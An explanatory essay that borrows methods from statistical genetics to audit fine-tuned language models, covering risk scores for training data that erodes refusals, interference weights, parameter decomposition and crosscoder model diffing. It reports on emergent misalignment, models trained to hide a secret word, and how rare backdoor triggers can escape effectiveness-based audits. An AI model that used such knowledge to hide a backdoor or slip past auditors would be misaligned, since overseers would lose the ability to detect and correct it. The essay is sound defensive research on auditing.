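*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* applies a similar idea to training data. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, and the paper's method estimates how much each example contributes.

The researchers first make two reference models. They fine-tune an aligned model on harmful answers, and call the resulting weight difference the danger direction. They then train the same starting model with DPO on safety preferences to get a safety direction. For each training example, they compute the weight change that one training step on it would cause. The score is

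risk = Σ uᵢ(dᵢ − sᵢ)

where uᵢ is the example's change to weight i, and dᵢ and sᵢ are the entries of the danger and safety directions. Before adding up, they scale each of the three to length 1 within every weight matrix.

This is the same arithmetic as a polygenic score, with the weight changes in place of a person's variants and dᵢ − sᵢ in place of the estimated effects. But a height score uses effects averaged over millions of people, while this score gets them from one harmful model and one safe one. This is a bit like estimating the effect of every SNP by comparing one tall person with one short one, although the comparison between models is better controlled because both start from the same weights. The researchers also confirmed that moving along the danger direction makes a model less safe.

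To test the scores, they ranked examples from Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, and chose five groups of 1,000 from different parts of the ranking. They fine-tuned a separate model on each group and measured what percentage of attacks with harmful prompts succeeded.

| Model | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
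| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The rates fell at every step in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction tested. A simpler method, which uses a separate network to rate the safety of each answer, gave almost as large a gap between the riskiest and safest groups (44 points on average, compared with 50). But it put all five groups in the right order in only one of six cases.

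The rankings of training examples also transferred from Llama 3.1 to Qwen3, even though weights from different base models can't be compared one by one. Examples ranked as risky using Llama 3.1 were also risky for Qwen3, with rates falling from 42.6% in the riskiest group to 1.6% in the safest.

Two of the paper's checks show how easily such a score can go wrong. When the updates weren't scaled to equal length, examples with short answers tended to get high scores whether or not they were risky, and the gap for Qwen3 shrank from 69 points to 13. When the updates were computed at a point where safety responds weakly to movement along the danger direction, the rate in the riskiest group fell from 71% to 38%, so the effects in the score depend on where in weight space they are measured.

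The researchers also tracked whole training runs on harmless data. The weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. The training method may partly explain this, because the harmless runs and the danger direction both used supervised fine-tuning, while the safety direction used DPO. A third direction, from supervised fine-tuning on harmless answers, would show how much of the movement is specific to danger. The training method can't explain the differences between the five groups, since all the models in that test were trained the same way.

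The loss of safety was far from proportional to the movement. As Qwen3 moved the first 6 units along the danger direction, its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then fell below 1 while the movement slowed. Geneticists often assume a similar pattern for diseases. In their liability-threshold model, many small effects add up to a hidden risk, and the disease appears only when the risk passes a threshold. In that situation, an additive score can rank people or training sets quite well, but it will predict the size of the change poorly.

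### A heritability estimate for models

None of these studies estimated heritability, but a large enough collection would make it possible. The approach below is hypothetical and based on the method used for height.

An auditor would start with N models fine-tuned from the same base and compute each one's weight difference, multiplying out B and A for LoRA adapters. The next step is to subtract, for each weight, the average change across all the models. The similarity K between two models is then the sum, over all weights, of the products of their remaining changes, scaled so that a model's similarity to itself averages 1. Finally, the auditor measures a behaviour score y for every model and finds the values of Vg and Ve that best fit

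Var(y) = K·Vg + I·Ve

The heritability is Vg/(Vg + Ve), as it was for height.

Researchers who study height divide each SNP count by its standard deviation, which assumes that every SNP explains about the same share of the variance. Scaling weight changes this way would give a parameter that changes only through rounding as much influence as one that changes in response to the training objective. Without the scaling, the weights that change most dominate K, and they are not always the ones that affect behaviour. Both approaches are worth trying.

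The result would mean something different from the heritability of human height, where Ve includes the effects of diet, illness and upbringing. A fine-tuned model has no such environment, because everything training did to it is in its weights. With fixed prompts and enough repeated samples, the weights determine the behaviour score almost completely. Ve then contains only measurement noise and any non-additive effects of the weights, so the heritability of a model's behaviour is mainly a test of whether the weights' effects are additive.

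An auditor could separate interactions from measurement noise by scoring every model twice with different prompts. Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 across models and the heritability is 0.6. Then 90% of the variance is repeatable. Additive effects explain two thirds of that repeatable variance, and interactions probably explain most of the rest. The auditor should leave out near-copies, because they behave alike for reasons beyond additive effects, including interactions, and would inflate the heritability estimate.

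Heritability also depends on which models the auditor trains. Suppose the variance in refusal rates is 20 units, of which 4 come from differences in training data, 12 from differences in learning rate, and 4 from measurement noise. The data and the learning rate both act through the weights, so if their effects add, the heritability is 16/20, or 80%. Another auditor who uses one learning rate for every model would get 4/8, or 50%. Both figures are correct for their own collections. If every model receives the same refusal training, that training contributes nothing to the variance, even if it is the reason the models refuse.

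Heritability in humans also depends on the population, but that population exists before geneticists study it. A heritability estimate for models would reflect the auditor's own choices in creating the population, so it would need to come with a full account of them. It also would not show how much of one particular model's behaviour came from a given set of weights.

### How many models it would take

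The accuracy formula from the height section gives an idea of how many models a score would need:

R² = h² / (1 + Mₑ/(N·h²))

Mₑ is now the number of independent directions in which the models' weights vary. The table uses a heritability of 0.5, so no score can have an R² above 0.5.

| Models (N) | Independent directions (Mₑ) | Expected R² |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 1,000 | 0.49 |
| 9,256 | 1,000 | 0.41 |
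| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00025 |

The first row matches the size of the face collection and the number of components that Dravid and colleagues kept. The second row treats all the adapters of one person as a single model. The truth for that collection is probably between the two.

Mₑ matters at least as much as the number of models, and correlation between weight changes reduces it. If pₖ is the share of the total variance along component k, then Mₑ = 1/Σpₖ². In the compressed face adapters of Grävinghoff and colleagues, the first component accounts for 3.1% of the variance, the first ten for 11.9% and the first 256 for 40.9%. Mₑ would be largest if the variance were spread evenly within each of these groups, but it would still be only about 450, far below the number of coordinates (79,872). These adapters come from one narrow kind of fine-tuning, and a collection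 of language models trained for many different purposes could have a much higher Mₑ.

Estimating heritability takes fewer models than building an accurate score. The standard error of the estimate is roughly √(2Mₑ)/N when the collection isn't much larger than Mₑ. For the first such study of height, with 3,925 people and an Mₑ of 60,000, this formula gives about 9 percentage points, close to the 8 that the researchers reported. With 1,000 models and an Mₑ of 1,000, the standard error is about 4.5 points. An auditor could then be fairly sure that additive effects explain about half the variance in a behaviour, even if the best available score explained only 17%. With the same 1,000 models but an Mₑ of a million, the standard error would be more than 100 points, making the estimate useless.

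Training a large collection of adapters can be feasible. A face adapter took about 220 seconds to train on one high-end GPU, so training 65,000 would take about 4,000 GPU-hours. Language model adapters each take more compute, and the auditor also has to measure the behaviour of each one.

The formula assumes that a behaviour's effects are spread over the directions in proportion to how much the models vary along them. This assumption could easily fail for the behaviours an auditor worries about most. If none of the reference models has a backdoor, they may hardly vary along the direction that produces one, and adding more models of the same kind won't help.

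### Recipe and lineage

An auditor might download thousands of models instead of training them, but many would be related. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reconstructed family trees of models from records on Hugging Face, where developers can state which model they started from. One IBM model had 146 known descendants over five generations. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were more alike than distant ones.

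The comparison used descriptions of the models, such as their tags and documentation, not their weights. But if related models also share weight changes and behaviours, family membership will create associations between the two, much as ancestry does in people. Suppose a collection has 100 families of ten models, and every model in half of the families is toxic. A program that only learns to recognise families will look nearly perfect if the auditor tests it on randomly held-out models, because other models from the same families are in the training set. On a new family, it would do no better than chance. Holding out whole families, as Dravid and colleagues held out whole people, prevents this inflated test score.

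The study also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. This would be odd if the changes were purely random, but a shift shared by all the children could explain it. With random changes of length 1, each child would be 1 unit from the parent, and two children would typically be about 1.4 units apart. If all the children also shared a shift of length 2 in another direction, each would be about 2.2 units from the parent, but two children would still be about 1.4 units apart.

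Developers' choices push models in common directions. The study found that descendants tend to move from many languages to English only, and from restrictive licences to permissive ones. If weights also shift in common directions, much of any weight difference is typical of fine-tuning in general. Removing that part would require subtracting the average change of the reference fine-tunes as well as the base model.

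Geneticists adjust for ancestry with principal components, and an auditor could do the same for model families and training recipes. This works only if the recipe and the behaviour sometimes vary separately. Adjustment couldn't separate them in Paul's comparison of healthy and harmful adapters, because every healthy adapter was trained with supervised fine-tuning and every harmful one with DPO.

Choosing the recipe and the training content independently for each model is safer. Putterman and colleagues did this with their Qwen2 adapters, drawing the learning rate, batch size and question sources separately. A high learning rate was therefore no more likely with one source than another, so the 62.5% accuracy in predicting sources probably measures what those adapters reveal about their data. Developers on Hugging Face make these choices together, and a third of the models there have no documentation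 page that might record them.

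## A one-layer transformer: measuring the effect of individual weights

Association studies need thousands of models because they infer a weight's effect from how the weight varies across a collection of models. In a small enough network, researchers can instead remove one connection and measure how much the predictions change. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. (This is a different Turner from the one who studied emergent misalignment.) They studied a whole trained network and not a weight difference, but their measurements give a distribution of effect sizes, which geneticists can only estimate indirectly.

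### Superposition and virtual weights

The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), but its residual stream, the running list of activations for each token, has only 256 numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the stream. At most 256 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more things than it has dimensions. This works fairly well because only a few of those things are present at a time.

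The overlap also affects the connections between input and output tokens. If an input token writes the list e into the stream and an output token reads it with the list u, their direct connection has strength e · u. This product is called a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it. Suppose an input token writes (1, 0) and the output that should follow it reads with (1, 0), so their virtual weight is 1. If an unrelated output reads with (0.6, 0.8), its virtual weight from the same input is 0.6, even though nothing in the training text supports a connection.

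With 4,096 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens, there are 16.8 million of these connections but only 2.1 million stored numbers to set them, so some connections inevitably come out wrong. Turner, Wu and Batson call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict the final "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection changes a prediction, the prediction gets worse. The path through attention also gives its highest score to a wrong token, "ely", and the path through the MLP neurons gives its highest score to "ATION", which would produce the nonexistent word ACETYLCHOLINATION. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that every path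 scores fairly highly.

To cover the whole model, the researchers replaced the MLP neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated things, with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. These came from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP. The researchers then listed every direct connection, or virtual weight, between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that run through attention. This expanded the 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

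### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A virtual weight's effectiveness is how much it moves the model's output, for better or worse. Turner, Wu and Batson estimate the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two predictions are, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to an output token,

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² · p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source (1 if the input token is present and 0 if not) and p is the probability of the output token. They averaged over about 537 million tokens of text.

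Suppose w is 1 and the source is one token in every 1,000. If the output token has a probability of 0.2 whenever the source is present, the effectiveness is 0.00008. If that probability is 0.00001 instead, the effectiveness is 16,000 times smaller. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the network already make its output token nearly impossible.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss from removing it. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. In the earlier example, the weight is 1 and its output token has a probability of 0.2. Removing the weight makes that token less likely and every other token more likely, so the loss rises by 0.865 nats if the output token comes next and falls by 0.135 nats if another token does. The weight is therefore helpful overall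 if its output token comes next more than 13.5% of the time, whereas "utions" follows "IN" 0% of the time.

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the researchers needed about a billion tokens to measure helpfulness and could measure it only for samples of weights. Effectiveness takes much less computation, and they calculated it for all 331 million weights.

The connection from "IN" to "utions" is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". The top connections by effectiveness are all plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second. Sorting by weight size works well for some features and badly for others. A feature for Chinese text has large weights that are also helpful. A feature for the ends of French words has its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, where they are useless or harmful. A third feature responds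 to new lines in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from word positions. Those inputs arrive by two routes that nearly cancel, so anyone who read the weights of only one route would misinterpret the feature.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) had already shown in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* why a size cutoff can't fix this. They chose a sparse set of true connections between 128 inputs and 128 outputs, and trained a network to reproduce them through a bottleneck of 16 dimensions. The real and interference weights overlapped heavily in size. In a simpler version, they trained the network twice from different random starting points. The real weights were positive both times, while the interference weights were unrelated across the two runs.

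An auditor might fine-tune a model twice with different random seeds and distrust any weight change that doesn't recur. Nobody seems to have tried this for auditing. The test could discard real changes, because in some versions of the toy model the two runs produced quite different solutions to the same problem. Olah and colleagues describe all their results as very preliminary.

### How unequal the effects are

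Turner, Wu and Batson removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Guessing all tokens with equal probability gives a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model's loss is 3.38, so training reduced the loss by 4.94 nats. Removing 70% of the virtual weights undoes about 0.2% of that reduction. Keeping only 1% of them, roughly as many numbers as the original model stores, raises the loss substantially.

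In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, about 13% had no effect, and the rest were harmful on average. The 47.6% means little by itself, because a weight with a negligible effect has about an even chance of getting a positive estimate. But tens of per cent of the weights had helpful effects that were distinguishable from zero.

About 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the summed positive helpfulness, and 13.6% accounted for 99%. Scaled up to the whole model, these shares are 8 million and 45 million weights. The network's performance is therefore highly polygenic by this measure, with a minority of fairly strong effects and very many weak ones.

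A GWAS would detect mainly the strong effects, and the method used to estimate the heritability of height gives only a single variance for all effects. In the language model, each sampled effect is measured individually, and the effects do not cluster around one typical size. Among the connections from "IN", effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between connections that work and connections that don't, so the number of weights that "matter" depends entirely on the chosen threshold.

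The published figures also allow a rough check of additivity. The helpful effects in the sample add up to 0.000144 nats and the harmful ones to 0.0000112. If the sample is representative, the total effect of all 331 million weights should be about 5.7 nats, compared with the actual 4.94. That is closer than I would expect from chance alone, but about 190 weights account for 90% of the helpful effects in the sample, so the estimate could easily be far off. The method also counts some effects twice, since a connection into a feature and a connection out of it are both credited with the feature's effect.

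### From a whole network to a weight difference

An auditor couldn't apply these measurements directly to a large fine-tuned model. Helpfulness takes a lot of computation even with one layer, and Turner, Wu and Batson say that neither measure scales well to the largest models. The effects of fine-tuning may also be distributed differently from those of the original training. And nobody can reset a single virtual weight in the stored parameters, because changing a token's list e changes its connections to every output at once.

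An auditor could compute the virtual weights of the base and fine-tuned models separately and subtract them. This is straightforward for direct connections between tokens, because the two models usually share a vocabulary. For connections that involve features, the auditor would first have to match the features of the two models. This method is only a proposal so far.

Averaging over ordinary text can hide backdoors, because effectiveness is proportional to how often the source appears. A connection from a trigger that occurs once in 100 million tokens would score 100,000 times lower than an otherwise identical connection from a token that occurs once in 1,000. An auditor who discarded ineffective weights to get a readable model could remove the backdoor from that model while it remained in the real network.

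An auditor also may not be able to ignore interference weights that really are accidental. Olah and colleagues suspect that these weights matter much less for alignment than real weights do, but they aren't fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail.

Measuring effects one at a time can be badly misleading when parts of a network can replace each other. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise patterns in synthetic financial charts. Accuracy rose from 13.6% to 98.5%. It stayed the same when they reset the changes in the attention value and output matrices, which determine what information attention moves. But when they kept only those changes, accuracy was 82.2%, which is 81% of the improvement.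 Keeping only the MLP changes recovered 99% of it.

The attention changes contributed nothing when measured by removal. In the earlier example of a refusal that needs two layers in sequence, removal would assign each layer 100% of the credit. Here it assigns almost none to either group, because either one alone can produce most of the gain. The amount of overlap depends on the task. For recognising aircraft, resetting the attention changes lowered performance by 6.1 percentage points, and keeping only those changes recovered 43% of the gain.

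### The problem of units

Tens of millions of helpful connections is a lot for a network with 2.9 million parameters. Turner, Wu and Batson think the count reflects their choice of units more than the network, because the same model can be dense in one basis (the set of axes used to describe it) and sparse in another. Suppose fine-tuning changes 10,000 weights by 0.01 each. The change is spread evenly across those weights in the usual axes, but with a new axis that points along the change, it is a single coordinate of length 1.

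This trick works for any weight difference, so it proves nothing on its own. It is circular in the same way as testing for enrichment in the neurons that changed most. Showing that some units are better requires other evidence, for example that they describe many behaviours at once or predict the effect of removing them.

Geneticists start with natural units. DNA is a sequence of letters, parents pass on letters, not blends, and a SNP count of 0, 1 or 2 means the same thing in everyone. Geneticists choose units only when they group variants into genes or pathways, but researchers studying a network's parameters have to choose them from the start. Zhu and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning showed that some matrices can be rotated without changing the model's outputs. Neurons are a partial exception, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

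The strongest directions of the weight difference seem to be better units of analysis for fine-tuning than its individual entries. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) split the change in CLIP's attention matrices into its main directions and matched them to phrases. After fine-tuning on photographs of flowers, the top directions matched phrases such as "alpine flowers". The main directions of the full matrices had barely changed, so comparing them before and after fine-tuning would have revealed little.

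Liao and colleagues tested whether directions with readable labels affect behaviour by removing those with task-related labels from models that kept only the attention changes. In all five settings, this reduced performance more than removing the same number of random directions. They also retrained the model on the same charts with generic text labels in place of financial ones. The number of attention heads with readable financial directions fell from 41 to zero, so the method doesn't find financial directions regardless of the training data. The original financial text labels overlapped with the vocabulary used to read the directions, which made the test easier than a real audit.

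### Learning the units from the network

Braun and colleagues at Goodfire use training to find the units, an approach called parameter decomposition. They express each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes another. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each word, and training reduces the number needed.

Removing any combination of the pieces that a word doesn't need, completely or partly, must not change the prediction. During training, the program searches for the combinations that change the prediction most. Without this requirement, it could create a separate piece for every training example, which would reproduce the outputs perfectly but explain nothing.

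The researchers applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 were in use, and an average word position needed 205 of them. The number in use stayed about the same when they allowed half as many pieces or up to four times as many. This is encouraging because it means the method's settings alone don't determine the count.

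The description is still fairly inaccurate. The original model's loss is 2.71, and Braun and colleagues get 2.72 with all the pieces active. With only the pieces the method marks as needed, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached 3.02 after 8% of its training. A long enough search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal ruined the predictions.

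One of their examples shows that a short explanation can mislead. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With all but six pieces removed, the probability is 0.895, but if an adversary chooses how much of the other pieces to leave in, it falls below 0.0005. A more robust explanation needs 150 pieces, and it still gives "her" a probability of 0.443 under the same kind of attack. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but many others affect it in the original model, much as peripheral genes affect a disease.

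A matrix also has many possible decompositions. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) narrows the choice by tying each piece of a matrix to a feature of the activations. Cao and colleagues tested the idea on one matrix in each of three language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. For each piece, they gave an AI judge four texts that activated it and one that belonged to another piece, and asked for the odd one out. On Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with pieces from the Goodfire method. As future work, they suggest using their approach to compare a fine-tuned model with its base.

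Developers could instead train networks whose weights are mostly zero. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports that for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in such networks, an automated system could explain when the weight matters, compared with 5% to 9% in ordinary networks. This approach won't help an auditor who receives an ordinary model that is already trained.

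### Learning which changes matter

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) works directly with the weight difference. It ranks the existing units, mostly single rows or columns of weight matrices, by learning a score for each. At each step, the program picks a random number k and builds a hybrid model in which roughly the k highest-scoring units have their fine-tuned values and the others have their base values. It then adjusts the scores to reduce the hybrid's loss. The first adjustment closely resembles a ranking by first-order effects, and later ones can account for how the changes work together.

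They tried this on models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as bad medical advice or French questions with German answers. The top 0.1% of the weight difference recovered nearly all the improvement in loss on new examples of the same task. Reproducing the side effects, such as bad behaviour on unrelated questions, usually took more of the difference. In some cases a tiny subset of the changes kept the trained behaviour with almost none of the side effects. But in Qwen 2.5 14B, bad medical advice and broader misalignment appeared together as the researchers added more of the changes.

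These results come from real weight differences and make fine-tuning look much less polygenic than the random-deletion experiments did. However, the program searches for units that work well without the others. As with the six pieces for "her" and the attention changes in CLIP, the top 0.1% may be enough to produce the behaviour even if the remaining 99.9% also contributes to it in the full model.

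The learned ranking also did well on a replica of the 2025 toy model, beating the filters that Olah and colleagues proposed. Keeping only the top-ranked virtual weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, because the ranking put the harmful interference weights last.

Arora and colleagues also applied the method to refusals in two Llama models. In both, refusals depended on a small share of the weight difference that other abilities mostly didn't rely on. The selected units were clearly enriched in some layers of the larger model, but spread fairly evenly over the smaller one. Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions specific to safety, but the two results may be compatible, since a few important rows might barely influence the directions Ponkshe and colleagues tested.

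## Sparse-feature comparison of base and fine-tuned models

Model diffing compares the activations of the base and fine-tuned models on the same text, rather than analysing the difference in their weights. Its most developed form describes the activations as a short list of features that people can name, such as one for requests the model should refuse. An auditor can read the list, then test a feature by strengthening it and seeing what the model writes. Polygenic scores and enrichment ratios provide neither named features nor this test, so model diffing is the strongest alternative to them.

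### Sparse autoencoders

Because of superposition, a single number in the residual stream usually mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here h is the activation at one token, each d is the direction of one feature, each f is zero or a positive number that measures how active the feature is, and b is a constant. The dictionary has many more features than h has numbers. In the classic version, training minimises

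loss = |h − reconstruction|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

where |d| is the length of d and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term punishes inaccuracy. The second punishes activity, so nearly all the f values are zero at any one token.

Researchers name a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a person or a language model what those texts have in common. They test the feature by adding its direction to the activations while the model generates text, which is called steering.

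### One dictionary for two models

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024, which learns one dictionary of features for both models. If an auditor instead trained a separate autoencoder on each model, the two dictionaries might divide up the same activations differently, and it would be hard to tell which features correspond.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied it to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They ran both models on the same web pages and conversations and recorded the activations at layer 13, the middle of the network. An encoder takes the pair of activations and produces a single set of f values. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from it:

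base activation ≈ f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + …

chat activation ≈ f₁d₁(chat) + f₂d₂(chat) + …

Each feature therefore has one level of activity but two directions. Training minimises

loss = (base error)² + (chat error)² + λ Σ fⱼ(|dⱼ(base)| + |dⱼ(chat)|)

If only the chat model uses a feature, its base direction has nothing to rebuild and should shrink to zero. Researchers measure this with

Δnorm = ½(1 + (|d(chat)| − |d(base)|) / the larger of the two lengths)

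Δnorm is 0.5 when the two directions have equal length and 1 when the base direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if its Δnorm is between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if it is above 0.9, and base-only if it is below 0.1.

### Features that only look new

With the original loss, the crosscoder classified 3,176 features in Gemma as chat-only. Most of them were also in the base model, so chat training had not introduced them. Minder and colleagues traced the misclassification to the penalty term, which can cause it in two ways.

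In what they call complete shrinkage, the penalty erases a weak feature. Suppose a feature has an activity of 1, a true length of 1 in the chat model and a true length of 0.15 in the base model. If the crosscoder gives its base direction length n, the base part of the loss is

(0.15 − n)² + λn

This is smallest at n = 0.15 − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, this value is negative, so the best allowed length is zero. The chat direction shrinks only from 1 to 0.8. Δnorm is then exactly 1, although the base model has 15% of the feature. A GWAS threshold can similarly treat a small effect as no effect.

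The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is no lower for one shared feature than for two separate ones. A shared feature with an activity of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same activity and length have a penalty of λ each, which also totals 2λ. The researchers found pairs of this kind that pointed in exactly the same direction.

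To detect both problems, they calculated the multiple of each feature's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple should be near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a feature that both models have equally. They calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. A high ratio in the missed part indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio in the rebuilt part indicates decoupling.

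Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder, called BatchTopK, without the length penalty. It enforces sparsity by keeping only the most active features in each batch of text, about 100 per token on average. Training no longer pushes a weak base direction to zero, and splitting a shared feature in two uses up two of the roughly 100 places. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

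Many of these features are also surprisingly specific. One responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" Another responds to a user who dislikes French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb. A separate feature responds to requests for harmful instructions. Others respond when the user states something false. An auditor learns far more about chat training from a list like this than from knowing that layers 10 to 15 have an enrichment of 2.

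### How much of the change the features capture

Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in behaviour the features explain. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, swapped the part that the crosscoder could reconstruct for its chat version, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They calculated the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's on 512 conversations. The replacement removed 59% of the divergence over whole responses and 78% over the first few tokens.

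They next did the reverse, taking from the chat model only the part of its activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over whole responses, this removed slightly more of the divergence than the features did. The unreconstructed part therefore contains at least as much information about chat behaviour as the features do, except at the start of a response, where the features removed much more of the divergence.

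The two percentages add up to more than 100, so neither is a share of a total, as heritability is. This can happen because KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in predictions when the shift is small. For example, if the features and the remainder each supplied half of the shift, in the same direction, either one alone would remove 75% of the divergence.

Within the BatchTopK dictionary, Δnorm did identify features that matter. The researchers ranked the top 3,176 features by Δnorm and added each half separately to the base activations. The more chat-specific half removed 50% of the divergence over the first few tokens, and the other half removed 6%. But copying the chat model's full activations only at the template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, worked about as well as the better half without using any features. Much of chat behaviour seems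 to depend on these few positions.

A crosscoder also can't tell a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses on new occasions, because both models share the same f values. Suppose the base model has a feature for apologies that is active when a character in a story says sorry, and chat training makes it active before refusals as well. Minder and colleagues call distinguishing these cases an open problem. The distinction matters because many researchers think fine-tuning mostly redirects existing abilities.

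### Forecasting side effects

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to use crosscoder features to predict what fine-tuning had damaged. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on about 200 million tokens of general text, without using the fine-tuning data. They identified the features that had become stronger or weaker, and had a language model describe each one and assign it to a subject.

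They first tested this on three models that had been made to forget hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. They checked whether the subjects of the changed features matched the subjects in which the models' general test scores had fallen. Accuracy was between 92% and 98%, compared with 47% for random guessing. This is impressive because making a model forget about biological weapons can damage its knowledge of ordinary biology in ways that are hard to foresee.

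The other tests are less convincing. Kassem, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on insecure code, which caused emergent misalignment, and reported that their method was 92.2% accurate at identifying the subjects whose scores fell. They also reported that 91.5% of the subjects it flagged had lower scores, and that it found 63% of all the subjects whose scores fell. Together, these figures imply that scores fell in about 18% of subjects, so answering "unaffected" every time would be right about 82% of the time.

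The test for harmful behaviour measured how many of the features whose descriptions matched the model's misaligned answers had become stronger. The share was 68.2% after training on insecure code, 82.2% after training on ten examples of absolute obedience, and 92.9% after training on ordinary instructions. In all three cases, accuracy equals the share of true cases found and there are no false alarms, as happens when a test contains only true cases. On such a test, a method that called every feature "stronger" would score 100%. For the ordinary instructions, GPT-4o scored 94.1% by predicting from the topic of the training data, without access to the model's activations.

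### A simpler trace of narrow training

Insecure code and obedience examples are narrow training sets, in which every example has the same theme. An auditor may not need a dictionary for models trained this way. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had given a known quirk. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

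The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on 10,000 unrelated web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations over all the texts. To interpret this average, they inserted it into a prompt and looked at which words the model then predicted. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also used the average to steer the models. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

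They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. Other agents could only question the two models. A grader scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had found the general aim and 4 or 5 meant it had also found most of the details.

| Information given to the agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
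|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| None | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The average difference adds up the effects of every earlier weight change without identifying any of them, and the random variation between texts mostly cancels out. In this respect it is more like a polygenic score than a crosscoder, but it still produces something an auditor can read.

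The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If all the training documents are about baking, a model can lower its loss by favoring baking whatever the input is about. To test this, the researchers reset the component of the activations along the average difference to its base-model value. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, and loss on ordinary text fell in two.

Adding one unrelated document for every ten in the training set weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of related and unrelated documents, the agents no longer reliably found even the general aim. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Success on narrowly trained models is therefore weak evidence that a method, whether a crosscoder or one borrowed from genetics, would work on a commercial assistant.

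Crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning for a different reason. Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature of length 1 that is active at one token in 1,000. Ignoring it adds only 0.001 to the average squared error. Ignoring a shared feature of length 5 that is active at one token in ten adds 2.5 for each model. A crosscoder can learn only a limited number of features, so it learns the shared one, even if the rare one causes the behaviour that worries the auditor.

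Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the loss to correct this. They added the term

delta loss = |(actual difference in activations) − (difference predicted by the features)|²

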